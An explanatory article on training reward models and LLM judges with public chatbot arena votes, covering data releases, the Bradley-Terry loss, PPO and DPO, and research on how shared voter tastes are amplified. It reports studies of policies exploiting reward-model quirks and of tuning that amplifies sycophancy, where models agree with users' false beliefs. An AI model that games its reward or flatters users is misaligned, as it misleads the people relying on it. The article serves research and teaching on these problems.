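# Reward models and LLM judges trained on public arena votes

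## How arena votes become training data

A chatbot arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its operators turn the votes into a public ranking of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants.

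After a language model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it towards the answers people prefer, which requires many human comparisons. Paid annotators are expensive. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) quoted an outside estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on such data for its Llama 2 model. Arena visitors provide comparisons for free, and the operators have published some of them. Developers have used these votes to train automatic scorers, which in turn steer the training of other language models, and to check how closely such scorers agree with people. If visitors share a bias towards long answers, for example, a scorer might learn it and pass it on to those models. Other developers train their scorers on more carefully labelled comparisons, which makes it possible to study how the source of the data affects the scorer.

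### A vote on Arena

The visitor writes the prompt, and the site suggests none. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can choose either answer, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The models' names appear only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes this procedure and a keyword filter that removes conversations mentioning a model or company name.

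The operators do not tell visitors what "better" means. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because they thought it too difficult to hold so many people to one grading rubric. Visitors are not paid. They come for free use of the models, more than 50 by early 2024, and in exchange accept terms that let the operators publish their conversations. A vote therefore records that one person preferred one answer on one occasion. It does not include a reason, and the visitor may have checked the facts or only skimmed the answers.

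Since a redesign in 2025, visitors can continue a conversation after voting. The site then draws two new models and gives both the conversation so far, including the winning answer. According to Arena (2025), about 70% of votes are the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes. For the other 30% of votes, the conversation leading up to the vote can include answers from several models.

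Chatbot Arena began as a project of LMSYS, a research collective, and the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS announced its move to a separate website in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). The company that grew out of the project changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. The vote count grew from about 53,000 in July 2023 to 240,000 in January 2024. By June 2026 it had passed 82 million, according to the chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, a news report from the same month, gives a much lower figure, "more than 10 million".

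On either count, only a small share of the votes is public. The four main releases of text votes total roughly 328,000, though they may overlap. That is about 0.4% of 82 million, or 3% of 10 million. In its 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024) promised to share 20% of the votes periodically and withheld the rest because developers could otherwise fit their models to the benchmark. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, commits to sharing "portions" without giving a percentage. Under the same policy, companies that test unreleased models on the site privately receive conversation data to help them improve those models. The public releases are therefore the minimum available to anyone for training, and the large laboratories may have more.

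### The public releases

The table lists the four releases. "Not stated" means the operators left the point out of their announcement. The licence in the last row comes from a catalogue entry, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*.

| Release | Announced | Period of the votes | Languages | Unsafe conversations | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 20 July 2023 | April–June 2023 | Language tag on every conversation | Flagged, not all removed | Not stated |
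| 55,000 | 2 May 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 100,000 | 11 February 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 140,000 | July 2025 | 17 April–25 July 2025 | Over 100, just over half English | Not stated | CC-BY-4.0 |

The 2023 dataset has 33,000 conversations from some 13,000 users and 20 models. Arena tried to remove every conversation with personal information, but deliberately kept some offensive ones so that researchers could study them. It attached the output of OpenAI's moderation tool and of its own toxicity detector. The announcement lists better training from human feedback among the possible uses, but includes a warning that the data are not meant for training chatbots without "appropriate filtering measures". A developer who skips the filtering will also train on votes between answers to abusive requests, where an answer may have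 won simply because it complied.

LMSYS (2024) released 55,000 votes for a competition on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, with $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to predict which answer a visitor had preferred, and the organisers scored them on another 25,000 hidden votes. The data cover more than 70 models and contain no personal information. The operators had scorers in mind from the start and suggested that the set could be "one of the best testbeds for reward modeling".

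Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2025) then released the 100,000 votes with *Arena Explorer*, a tool for sorting prompts by topic. Their topic analysis used only English prompts from June to August 2024, about 52,000 after removing duplicates, but the released set may not be limited in this way. The July 2025 set of 140,000 votes is the most detailed. Each row has the full conversation, the outcome (including "tie" and "both are bad"), topic labels, and counts of words and formatting. The Stanford catalogue has 128,287 items under its name, fewer than the 140,000 announced.

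CC-BY-4.0 allows anyone to reuse data, even commercially, if they credit the source. Such a licence may not settle whether arena votes can be reused, because every vote comes with two answers from models that may have their own terms. In the 2023 release, the operators asked users to respect the terms of each model whose answers they used directly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that many providers forbid customers to use model outputs to develop competing models, and they see a legal risk for companies that train on such data.

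### Reward models, judges and the Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers usually build one from an existing language model. In *Skywork-Reward*, for example, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) took two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, and replaced the final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that produces a score. An LLM judge instead reads one or more answers and writes a verdict or a grade, often with reasons.

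Reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A vote for one side already has this form. A "tie" or "both are bad" does not, so developers have to leave such votes out or find some way to encode them. (The Stanford catalogue counts a tie as half a win and "both are bad" as a loss.)

The standard way to learn from pairs uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one side wins. If d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, then

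P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

loss = −ln P

where P is the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the voter actually made. Training means adjusting the model, batch after batch, so that the loss shrinks.

Suppose a visitor asks how to get red wine out of a carpet and votes for answer A over answer B. The reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference d is 1, so the model gives the visitor's choice a probability P of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 1 − P, which is only 0.27 because the model already favoured A. If the visitor had voted for B, d would be −1, P would be 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31. Training would then raise B's score and lower A's in proportion to 0.73, a correction nearly three times as strong. If later training widens the gap in A's favour to 2, P for the vote for A rises to 0.88 and the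 loss falls to 0.13.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss, so a reward model's score means little unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. The formula also leaves out the visitor's reason for preferring A, so the model can lower the loss by using any feature of the text that helps predict votes, such as the correct advice about cold water or a neat list of bullet points.

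Liu and colleagues tried seven alternatives to this loss on the same data. The plain Bradley-Terry version scored highest, at 93.8% on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the correct answer above a wrong one. Most of the alternatives were within a point of it, which suggests that the choice of formula matters little.

Arena ranks models with the same formula, except that each model gets one score for all its answers. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) introduced style control, which adds to that calculation the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. A model then no longer gets credit for wins that those features predict. The adjustment corrects the ranking but does not change the votes. Because it relies on observed votes rather than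 an experiment, it cannot distinguish an answer that won because it was long from one that won because the extra length held better reasoning.

### From scores to a changed model: PPO and DPO

Preference tuning is the step in which developers adjust a language model (the "policy") towards preferred answers. There are two common ways to do it. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a reinforcement learning method and needs a reward model. One round goes roughly like this:

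1. The policy writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores the answer, say at 1.5.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model, of which it keeps a frozen copy. The penalty is β × ln(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the policy now gives to this answer, p₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, and β is a small number that the developer picks. If the answer has become 7.4 times as likely as before and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, which leaves 1.3.
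4. A further network estimates what the policy could expect to earn on this prompt, say 1.0. The answer did better than that by 0.3.
5. The program makes the words of that answer somewhat more likely. (After a worse result than expected, it makes them less likely.) PPO limits how far the probabilities can move in one round, hence "proximal".

The program then repeats this over many thousands of prompts, with no person involved. No voter has seen these new answers, so the program uses the reward model in place of voters.

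Training a policy against a reward model makes the policy very good at finding whatever the reward model scores highly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then tuned policies against one reward model and monitored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that point, the reward model used for tuning gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policies had begun to exploit its quirks. The method cannot detect a preference that all the labellers shared, since both halves of the data would contain it.

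Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The developer again keeps a frozen copy of the original model. For each pair, the program works out how much more or less likely the policy has become, compared with the copy, to write the chosen answer, and does the same for the rejected one. The difference between these two changes then takes the place of d in the Bradley-Terry loss:

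d = β × [ln(p/p₀) for the chosen answer − ln(p/p₀) for the rejected answer]

If the first logarithm is 4, the second is −6 and β is 0.1, then d is 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, as in the carpet example. Training lowers the loss further by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy writes no new answers during training. With arena votes, it learns from answers that other companies' models wrote months or years earlier, and each vote affects the policy directly.

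Developers also combine the two approaches. They can use a reward model to pick the best and worst of several new answers, then train on the resulting pairs with DPO. A reward model trained on arena votes can therefore shape a model whose developer never used the votes directly.

### The curated alternatives

Curated preference data are pairs that annotators have labelled under written guidelines, or that researchers have filtered and relabelled with help from trained annotators or strong models. Five sets are the most important to compare with arena votes.

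| Set | Year | Labellers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Crowdworkers | About 169,000 |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | GPT-4 | 340,025 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | About 1,000 annotators in the US | 10,681 |
| Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K | 2024 | Mostly another reward model | 81,973, later about 77,000 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Over 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists | 40,476 |

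HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set, is the closest of the five to an arena. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and, at each turn, to pick the more helpful and honest of two answers. In a separate task the workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer. For the most part the researchers let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, so "curated" is a generous word here. The main differences from Arena are that the workers had an assigned task and that they were few: Chiang and colleagues list 143 of them, against some 90,000 Arena users at the time. (They also list 338,704 conversations, and at two conversations to a pair this comes to the figure in the table.)

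Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human voters to label the answers in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then graded the four answers together from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given a written description of each grade and had to explain its grading. Arena visitors receive far less instruction. But GPT-4's errors and biases carry over into the preference pairs, all of which are based on its grades.

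NVIDIA's two HelpSteer datasets use several human annotators per answer. For HelpSteer2, at least three annotators graded each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.71 as the researchers clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators, then to 0.79 after they dropped answers on which annotators still differed widely. They discarded about half of all annotations. Because annotators graded answers one at a time, some pairs tied on helpfulness, and Liu and colleagues could extract only 7,221 pairs with a clear winner.

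For the later set, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare two answers directly, rate one as "slightly better" to "much better" than the other, and briefly justify the choice in writing. Three to five people judged each pair. Science questions required a relevant degree, and code questions required work experience as a software engineer. Annotators could search the web but not consult an LLM. The researchers dropped every pair for which at least one annotator found neither answer valid or the annotators strongly disagreed.

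Arena visitors write their own prompts, so two people almost never judge the same pair of answers, and nobody can tell a careless vote from an unusual taste. Datasets that filter out questions on which sensible people disagree look more reliable partly for that reason, but such questions are common in real use.

Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K by selecting from about 378,000 pairs in existing sets. They kept those they expected to teach a reward model the most, with a heavy emphasis on mathematics and code, and later removed around 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench. People labelled some of the pairs (those from HelpSteer2 and a set on refusing harmful requests), and GPT-4 labelled others. But for 59,539 of the original 81,973 pairs, nearly three quarters, Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, labelled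 them. Wang and colleagues, in the HelpSteer2 paper, list ArmoRM among the models trained on GPT-4's judgements, so most of this set indirectly reflects GPT-4's preferences.

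## Theory: why shared tastes survive training and random errors do not

A reward model trained on votes learns whatever features predict them. Simple algebra shows how much of these features would reach a tuned language model if training were perfect. Real training is imperfect, and experiments from 2026 show that the effect can be large for one feature and close to zero for another.

### What a reward model learns from votes

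Suppose voters compare many pairs of equally good answers. One answer in each pair has headings and bullet points, the other is plain text, and voters pick the formatted one 69% of the time. If the reward model gives the formatted answer a probability P of winning, its average loss is

−0.69 × ln P − 0.31 × ln(1 − P)

The loss is smallest when P is 0.69, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8. A well-trained reward model will therefore score formatted answers about 0.8 higher, even though they are no better. A model that ignored formatting would predict the votes less accurately, so this gap is not a training failure.

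Voters do not have to care about the feature itself. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a language model whose confident answers also tend to be correct. The reward model then learns to reward a confident tone, and tuning reinforces it.

Votes alone cannot separate shared taste from quality. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves this for a model in which each voter adds a personal bonus to every answer with a certain attribute, such as formatting, and then votes on quality plus bonus. Subtracting 0.8 from every voter's bonus and adding 0.8 to the quality of every formatted answer leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. The votes therefore fit equally well whether formatting is worth 0.8 and voters are neutral, or formatting is worth nothing and voters share a bias of 0.8. To choose between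 these explanations, developers need something besides the votes, such as a few judgements from people known to be unbiased, or their own decision about what counts as quality.

Votes can show how voters differ from one another, but the proof requires voters to have judged some of the same pairs, or to be linked by a chain of voters whose pairs overlap. Arena visitors almost never judge the same pair, so the proof does not cover them.

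### Random mistakes and shared tastes

Some visitors press the wrong button or vote after a glance. Suppose a random 20% of the votes in the formatting example flip. Formatted answers then win 0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 31% = 61.4% of the time, and the score gap falls from 0.80 to 0.46. If a share ε of votes flips, the distance from an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε (here from 19 points to 11.4), so the preference keeps its direction as long as fewer than half the votes flip. If voters had no taste for formatting, the flips would leave the split at 50%. Random errors could still produce a false preference by chance, but this becomes less likely as votes accumulate.

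Unlike random errors, a shared taste persists as votes accumulate. The margin of error on the 69% estimate falls from about 9 points with 100 votes to 0.9 points with 10,000, so the reward model's estimate that formatting is worth 0.8 becomes more precise. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case, in which annotators tend to prefer conventional answers even among equally correct ones. Even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve that taste.

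The main effect of random errors is that developers need more data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) finds that when good and bad answers are hard to separate, the number of pairs required grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of votes that are flipped. That factor is 2.8 when 20% of votes are flipped and 25 when 40% are. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels, 33.6% of them wrong, and still found the trend its theory predicts, with a slightly looser fit.

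Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed a random 30% of the labels in four real datasets, including Chatbot Arena votes, and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. The models kept 92–95% of their accuracy on the arena votes and 79–93% on HH-RLHF. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50% rather than reversing, as the algebra suggests. These percentages overstate how well the models held up, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A reward model that dropped from 70% accuracy to guessing would still keep 71% of its accuracy.

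Random errors also shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose correct answers beat wrong ones 95% of the time, a score gap of 2.94. If 20% of votes are flipped, the gap falls to 1.21. The gap for correctness was 3.7 times the gap for formatting before the flips, and is 2.6 times as large after them. Careless voting therefore increases the weight of formatting relative to correctness, although it does not create the taste for formatting.

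A taste can survive training even if only some voters share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the case of paid annotators whose judgement shifts under stress. If a fifth of the votes lean 15 points towards one kind of answer, the total leans by 3 points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.12. The paper's numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a shift in preference data. The same arithmetic applies to any taste that a minority of voters share and the rest do not oppose.

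### From a score gap to a changed policy

Averaged over the policy's answers, PPO's penalty for drifting is β times a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, hence "KL penalty". The policy that earns the most reward after this penalty has an exact formula:

p*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

- x is the prompt and y is one possible answer.
- p*(y|x) is the probability that the best policy gives to that answer.
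- p₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and exp is the exponential function.
- β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the policy drift further.
- Z(x) is the sum of p₀ × exp(r/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula follows because, at the optimum, reward minus penalty is equal for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting some probability to the first would improve the policy. DPO has the same optimum, with the reward implied by the policy itself.

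When comparing two answers, Z(x) cancels out and leaves a simpler rule:

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap/β)

Suppose the starting policy formats half its answers, so the old odds are 1 to 1. At β = 1, the gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 2.2, and the best policy formats 69% of its answers, the same share as in the votes. At β = 0.1, the value Ferrara and colleagues used in their experiments, the gap multiplies the odds by exp(8), or about 2,981, and the best policy formats about 99.97% of its answers.

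| Case | Votes for the formatted answer | Score gap | Formatted at β = 1 | Formatted at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 69% | 0.80 | 69% | 99.97% |
| Same taste, 20% of votes flipped | 61.4% | 0.46 | 61.4% | 99.0% |
| Slight taste | 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 77% |
| No taste, 20% of votes flipped | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

At a low β, random errors therefore do little to stop the policy from favoring the majority's taste. Nearly a third of voters preferred plain text, but the best policy would produce it only once in about 3,000 answers, or once in about 100 after random errors flip some votes.

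At β = 1, the trained policy matches the votes only if it starts out equally likely to write formatted and plain answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the final probability in this case as the starting probability times the reward model's probability, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. A policy that already formats 90% of its answers would end up formatting 95%, and one that never writes plain text would still never write it after training.

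*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups disagree, both standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. The paper traces the problem to the KL penalty, which uses a single setting, β, to control both how close the policy stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are. It proposes a separate setting for each. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the same exponential formula to show more generally that tuning can amplify errors in a reward model.

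### Why real training stops short of the optimum

The derivation assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and matches the voting shares exactly, that the taste is equally strong for every prompt, that the policy can take any form the formula requires, and that training continues until the policy can improve no further. In practice, developers stop after a limited number of steps.

Ferrara and colleagues measured the shortfall by planting a bias. They signed each answer with a first name that was woman-coded or man-coded and black-coded or white-coded. Sixty simulated annotators then voted partly on quality and partly on the name. When two answers differed only in the name's gender coding, the votes implied a score gap of 0.95 in favor of the woman-coded name. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts that the best policy would sign with a woman-coded name 99.99% of the time. The team tuned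 a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with DPO for 1,000 steps, and the share of its answers signed with a woman-coded name rose from 50% to 96%. On the formula's scale, the logarithm of the odds, that is about a third of the predicted increase.

The training budget explains part of this. In a follow-up experiment, the biased model was trained back towards an even split, using the exact correction given by the formula. After another 1,000 steps, it had moved roughly two thirds of the way.

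The formula predicted the results much less well with real annotators. Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 people. Annotators favoured answers that were clearly longer by an implied score gap of 0.99, and answers with Markdown (the markup behind headings and lists) by 0.98. Some of those wins presumably reflect better content. DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, or word pieces. But the share of answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, a change within the margin of error, while the formula would have predicted a share close to 100%.

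The tuned policy still favoured Markdown when ranking answers, however. Its implied scores predicted new votes 6.6 points more accurately when the two answers differed in formatting than when they did not. The preference had little effect on how the policy wrote its own answers, perhaps partly because formatting differed in only 26% of the judgements, while length differed in 59%.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that tuning is also slow when a policy's answers all receive similar scores, however accurate the reward model is. For example, a policy that formats nearly everything rarely produces the plain answers that would score differently. The formula is useful for finding which way a shared taste pushes a policy, but it doesn't reliably predict how far the policy will move.

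### When tuning amplifies sycophancy

The same reasoning applies to tastes with more serious consequences, such as a preference for answers that agree with a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that tuning makes a model agree more often when, among the answers the starting policy would write, agreeing answers carry more exponentially weighted reward than correcting ones. The size of the increase also depends on q × (1 − q), where q is the share of the starting policy's answers that agree, so there is no increase if that policy always corrects the mistake.

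They then trace the condition back to the votes. For each pair in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it, they convert the voting share into a score gap, then average the gaps. If the average favours agreement, light tuning makes the policy more sycophantic. Agreement can win most of the pairs and still have a negative average. Suppose it wins nine kinds of pair with 55% of the vote each, a gap of 0.20, but gets only 5% in the tenth, a gap of −2.94. The average is then about −0.11, and light tuning reduces sycophancy. Under heavy tuning, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse the result.

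These theorems assume unlimited votes and a policy that reaches the optimum, though one of them allows for a reward model that fits the votes imperfectly. To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests something false and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of candidates. On the other prompts, it had the opposite effect. The experiment supports the step from reward to behaviour but doesn't test the step from votes to reward, because it used finished reward models and did not vary the votes behind them.

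Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as in Arena and HH-RLHF but not UltraFeedback. Voters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and those are the beliefs expressed in the prompts they write. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

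A developer who knows that voters overrate some feature can try to correct for it. Ferrara and colleagues' method adds a term for voters' bias to the DPO loss so that the policy need not learn that bias, but the developer has to name the feature in advance. The method removed 81–95% of the shift towards the planted names and about half of the lengthening on MultiPref.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing the reward for one feature often shifts the training pressure to another. A typical correction measures how strongly the reward depends on length in a fixed set of answers and subtracts that amount, so it looks successful on those answers by construction. But the policy trains on its own answers, where features may correlate differently. If length no longer raises the reward, the policy can still gain from other features that the reward model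 overrates, such as a confident tone.

They prove that a fixed test set cannot rule this out. In their construction, the reward model, the correction and all test results stay the same, and only the starting policy changes. Depending on that policy, tuning with the corrected reward can improve quality without adding a bias, improve quality but add a bias, add a bias without improving quality, or simply lower quality. Even a fixed test set with perfect labels for true quality could not distinguish these outcomes. RewardBench and the headline accuracy of RewardBench 2 both rely on fixed test sets. A second theorem shows that developers can distinguish the outcomes by examining answers from the policies tuned before and after the correction, if they also measure true quality and the other suspect features.

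Both results assume single-turn conversations and policies that reach the KL optimum. The impossibility proof uses a simplified setting with linear rewards and normally distributed features. It shows that the confusion can occur but does not establish how often it does. The method tracks only the averages of features that someone has listed, so it would miss a bias outside the list.

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with and without a length penalty, using a Skywork reward model and GRPO, a relative of PPO. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%, while its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Tuning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty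 was responsible. It is less clear whether the penalty "redirected" pressure toward the reward model's preference for confidence, because hedges add words and a model may drop them simply to shorten its answers.

They also re-tested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter answers on one benchmark and longer ones on another. Of 30 published works on such corrections, none gave enough evidence to show that its correction had removed a bias without introducing another.

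Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiments. An existing length penalty, at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown rose from 62% under ordinary DPO to 70%. When they corrected only for gender in the experiment with names, the policy still signed with a black-coded name 98.6% of the time. That correction removed 28% of the gender bias, compared with 89% when they corrected for both gender and race.

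## Which reward models and judges were trained on the votes

Developers have disclosed that they trained at least five scorers at least partly on arena votes. One, a judge from 2023, was trained only on votes. Votes made up a small share of the training data for PairRM and InternLM2-Reward, and an unknown but possibly large share for two recent judges from NVIDIA. Researchers have also trained reward models on arena votes purely as experiments, as Shen and colleagues did to test random errors. Many developers do not publish their training data, so other vote-trained scorers probably exist.

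### Three early scorers

The people who ran the arena built the first judge trained on its votes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wanted a cheap, open replacement for GPT-4 as a judge. They tried Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, but it often failed to give its verdict in the required form. So they fine-tuned it on 20,000 single-turn arena votes to pick one of three outcomes: the first answer wins, the second wins, or a tie. They counted votes for "both are bad" as ties, so the judge could not learn to distinguish two good answers from two bad ones. The fine-tuning used no other preference data.

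PairRM is a much smaller model, built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a text encoder with about 0.4 billion parameters. It takes two answers together as input and predicts the winner. Its model card, by Jiang, lists six training sets: the 2023 release of arena votes, HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, comparisons of summaries, comparisons of answers based on web searches, and a set of synthetic answers. The card describes the training data as human preference annotations, although GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback.

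The list of PairRM's six training sets doesn't include proportions, but the sizes of the sets put a rough limit on the arena votes' share. If PairRM's developers used the arena votes, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback in full, the votes were about 6% of those three sets and a smaller share of all six. PairRM also takes in at most 412 tokens of each answer, roughly 300 words. The rest of a longer answer is left out, so PairRM could learn only part of any preference voters have for longer answers.

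InternLM2-Reward is a family of three reward models with 1.8 to 20 billion parameters. Its use of arena votes became known through *Great reward model, what dataset did you use to train?*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The user zolicsaki asked whether the training data included the 2023 votes, because the model predicted them so well. A member of the InternLM team confirmed using "a portion" of them after cleaning and filtering, which included removing toxic and unsafe data. LMSYS had recommended filtering when it released the votes. The team member did not mention ties or say how many votes remained.

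Arena conversations must be a tiny share of InternLM2-Reward's training data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) class the InternLM2-Reward models as Bradley-Terry reward models and put their training data at 2.4 million pairs, with a focus on English and Chinese. Even if all 33,000 arena conversations were included, they would make up only 1.4% of the pairs.

A reward model may agree with votes simply because it trained on them, which is a problem for testing. On a later set of arena votes, the 7-billion-parameter version predicts 62.1% of them, about the same as an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model (62.2%).

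### NVIDIA's judges and the 2025 votes

NVIDIA trained judges on arena votes, then used those judges to tune chat models it released. This is the clearest documented case of arena votes influencing a finished model. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603*, a model card from March 2026, describes a generative reward model, which is an LLM judge trained to supply rewards. NVIDIA built it on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and used it to tune Nemotron 3 Super. NVIDIA tuned Nemotron 3 Nano with an earlier judge from December 2025, and FriendliAI hosts a copy of that judge's card. Both cards list samples from HelpSteer3 and from the July 2025 release of 140,000 votes.

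The judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about them, and gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 ("Response 1 is much better") to 6 ("Response 2 is much better"). NVIDIA's method for such judges comes from the HelpSteer3 work, in which Wang and colleagues prompted a model to predict these scores and rankings, then trained it with GRPO. GRPO samples several evaluations of the same pair and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

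Arena votes do not fit this format well. A vote records which response won but not by how much, and it includes no helpfulness scores. The six-point ranking also has no middle value for ties. NVIDIA must have converted the votes somehow and presumably dropped the ties, but the card doesn't describe either step.

The card does disclose one filter, which kept votes from "commercial-friendly models only". Many providers restrict the reuse of their models' answers, so NVIDIA's filter probably removed most votes involving the leading proprietary models. If so, the judge was trained mainly on comparisons between open models, with fewer examples of how the arena's top-ranked models write.

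The card does not include the number of votes that passed. If all 140,000 had qualified, they would outnumber the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference by more than three to one. If only a tenth did, they would still make up about a quarter of the two sets combined. The mixture also includes an unknown number of other chat and safety preferences. NVIDIA does not use the votes in every judge. Its *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle*, which rates how well an answer follows a principle chosen by the user, lists only HelpSteer3 as training data.

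| Scorer | Base model | Arena votes | Share of preference data | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna judge, 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 20,000 | All | Third outcome, with "both are bad" |
| PairRM, 2023 | DeBERTa-v3-large | 2023 release | Under about 6% if the sets were used whole | Not stated |
| InternLM2-Reward, 2024 | InternLM2 | Filtered part of the 2023 release | At most 1.4% | Not stated |
| NVIDIA's judges, 2025 and 2026 | Qwen3-235B (2026 judge) | Part of the 140,000 release | Not stated, possibly large | Not stated |

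Entrants in the Kaggle competition also built scorers from the 55,000-vote release, since their task was to predict those votes. None of the disclosures above mentions the 100,000-vote release of February 2025.

### Mixtures that may include the votes

The available record does not show whether some widely used reward models were trained on arena votes. One example is Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained them on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, which they collected from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face whose licences allowed it. The pool includes the earlier Skywork set and Preference700K, a collection of eight other sets, but the appendix on the pool's composition does not list the remaining sources.

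That appendix states that over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models. Those pairs could still include arena votes, because every arena vote compares two answers written by models. All four public releases together would make up less than 1% of the pool.

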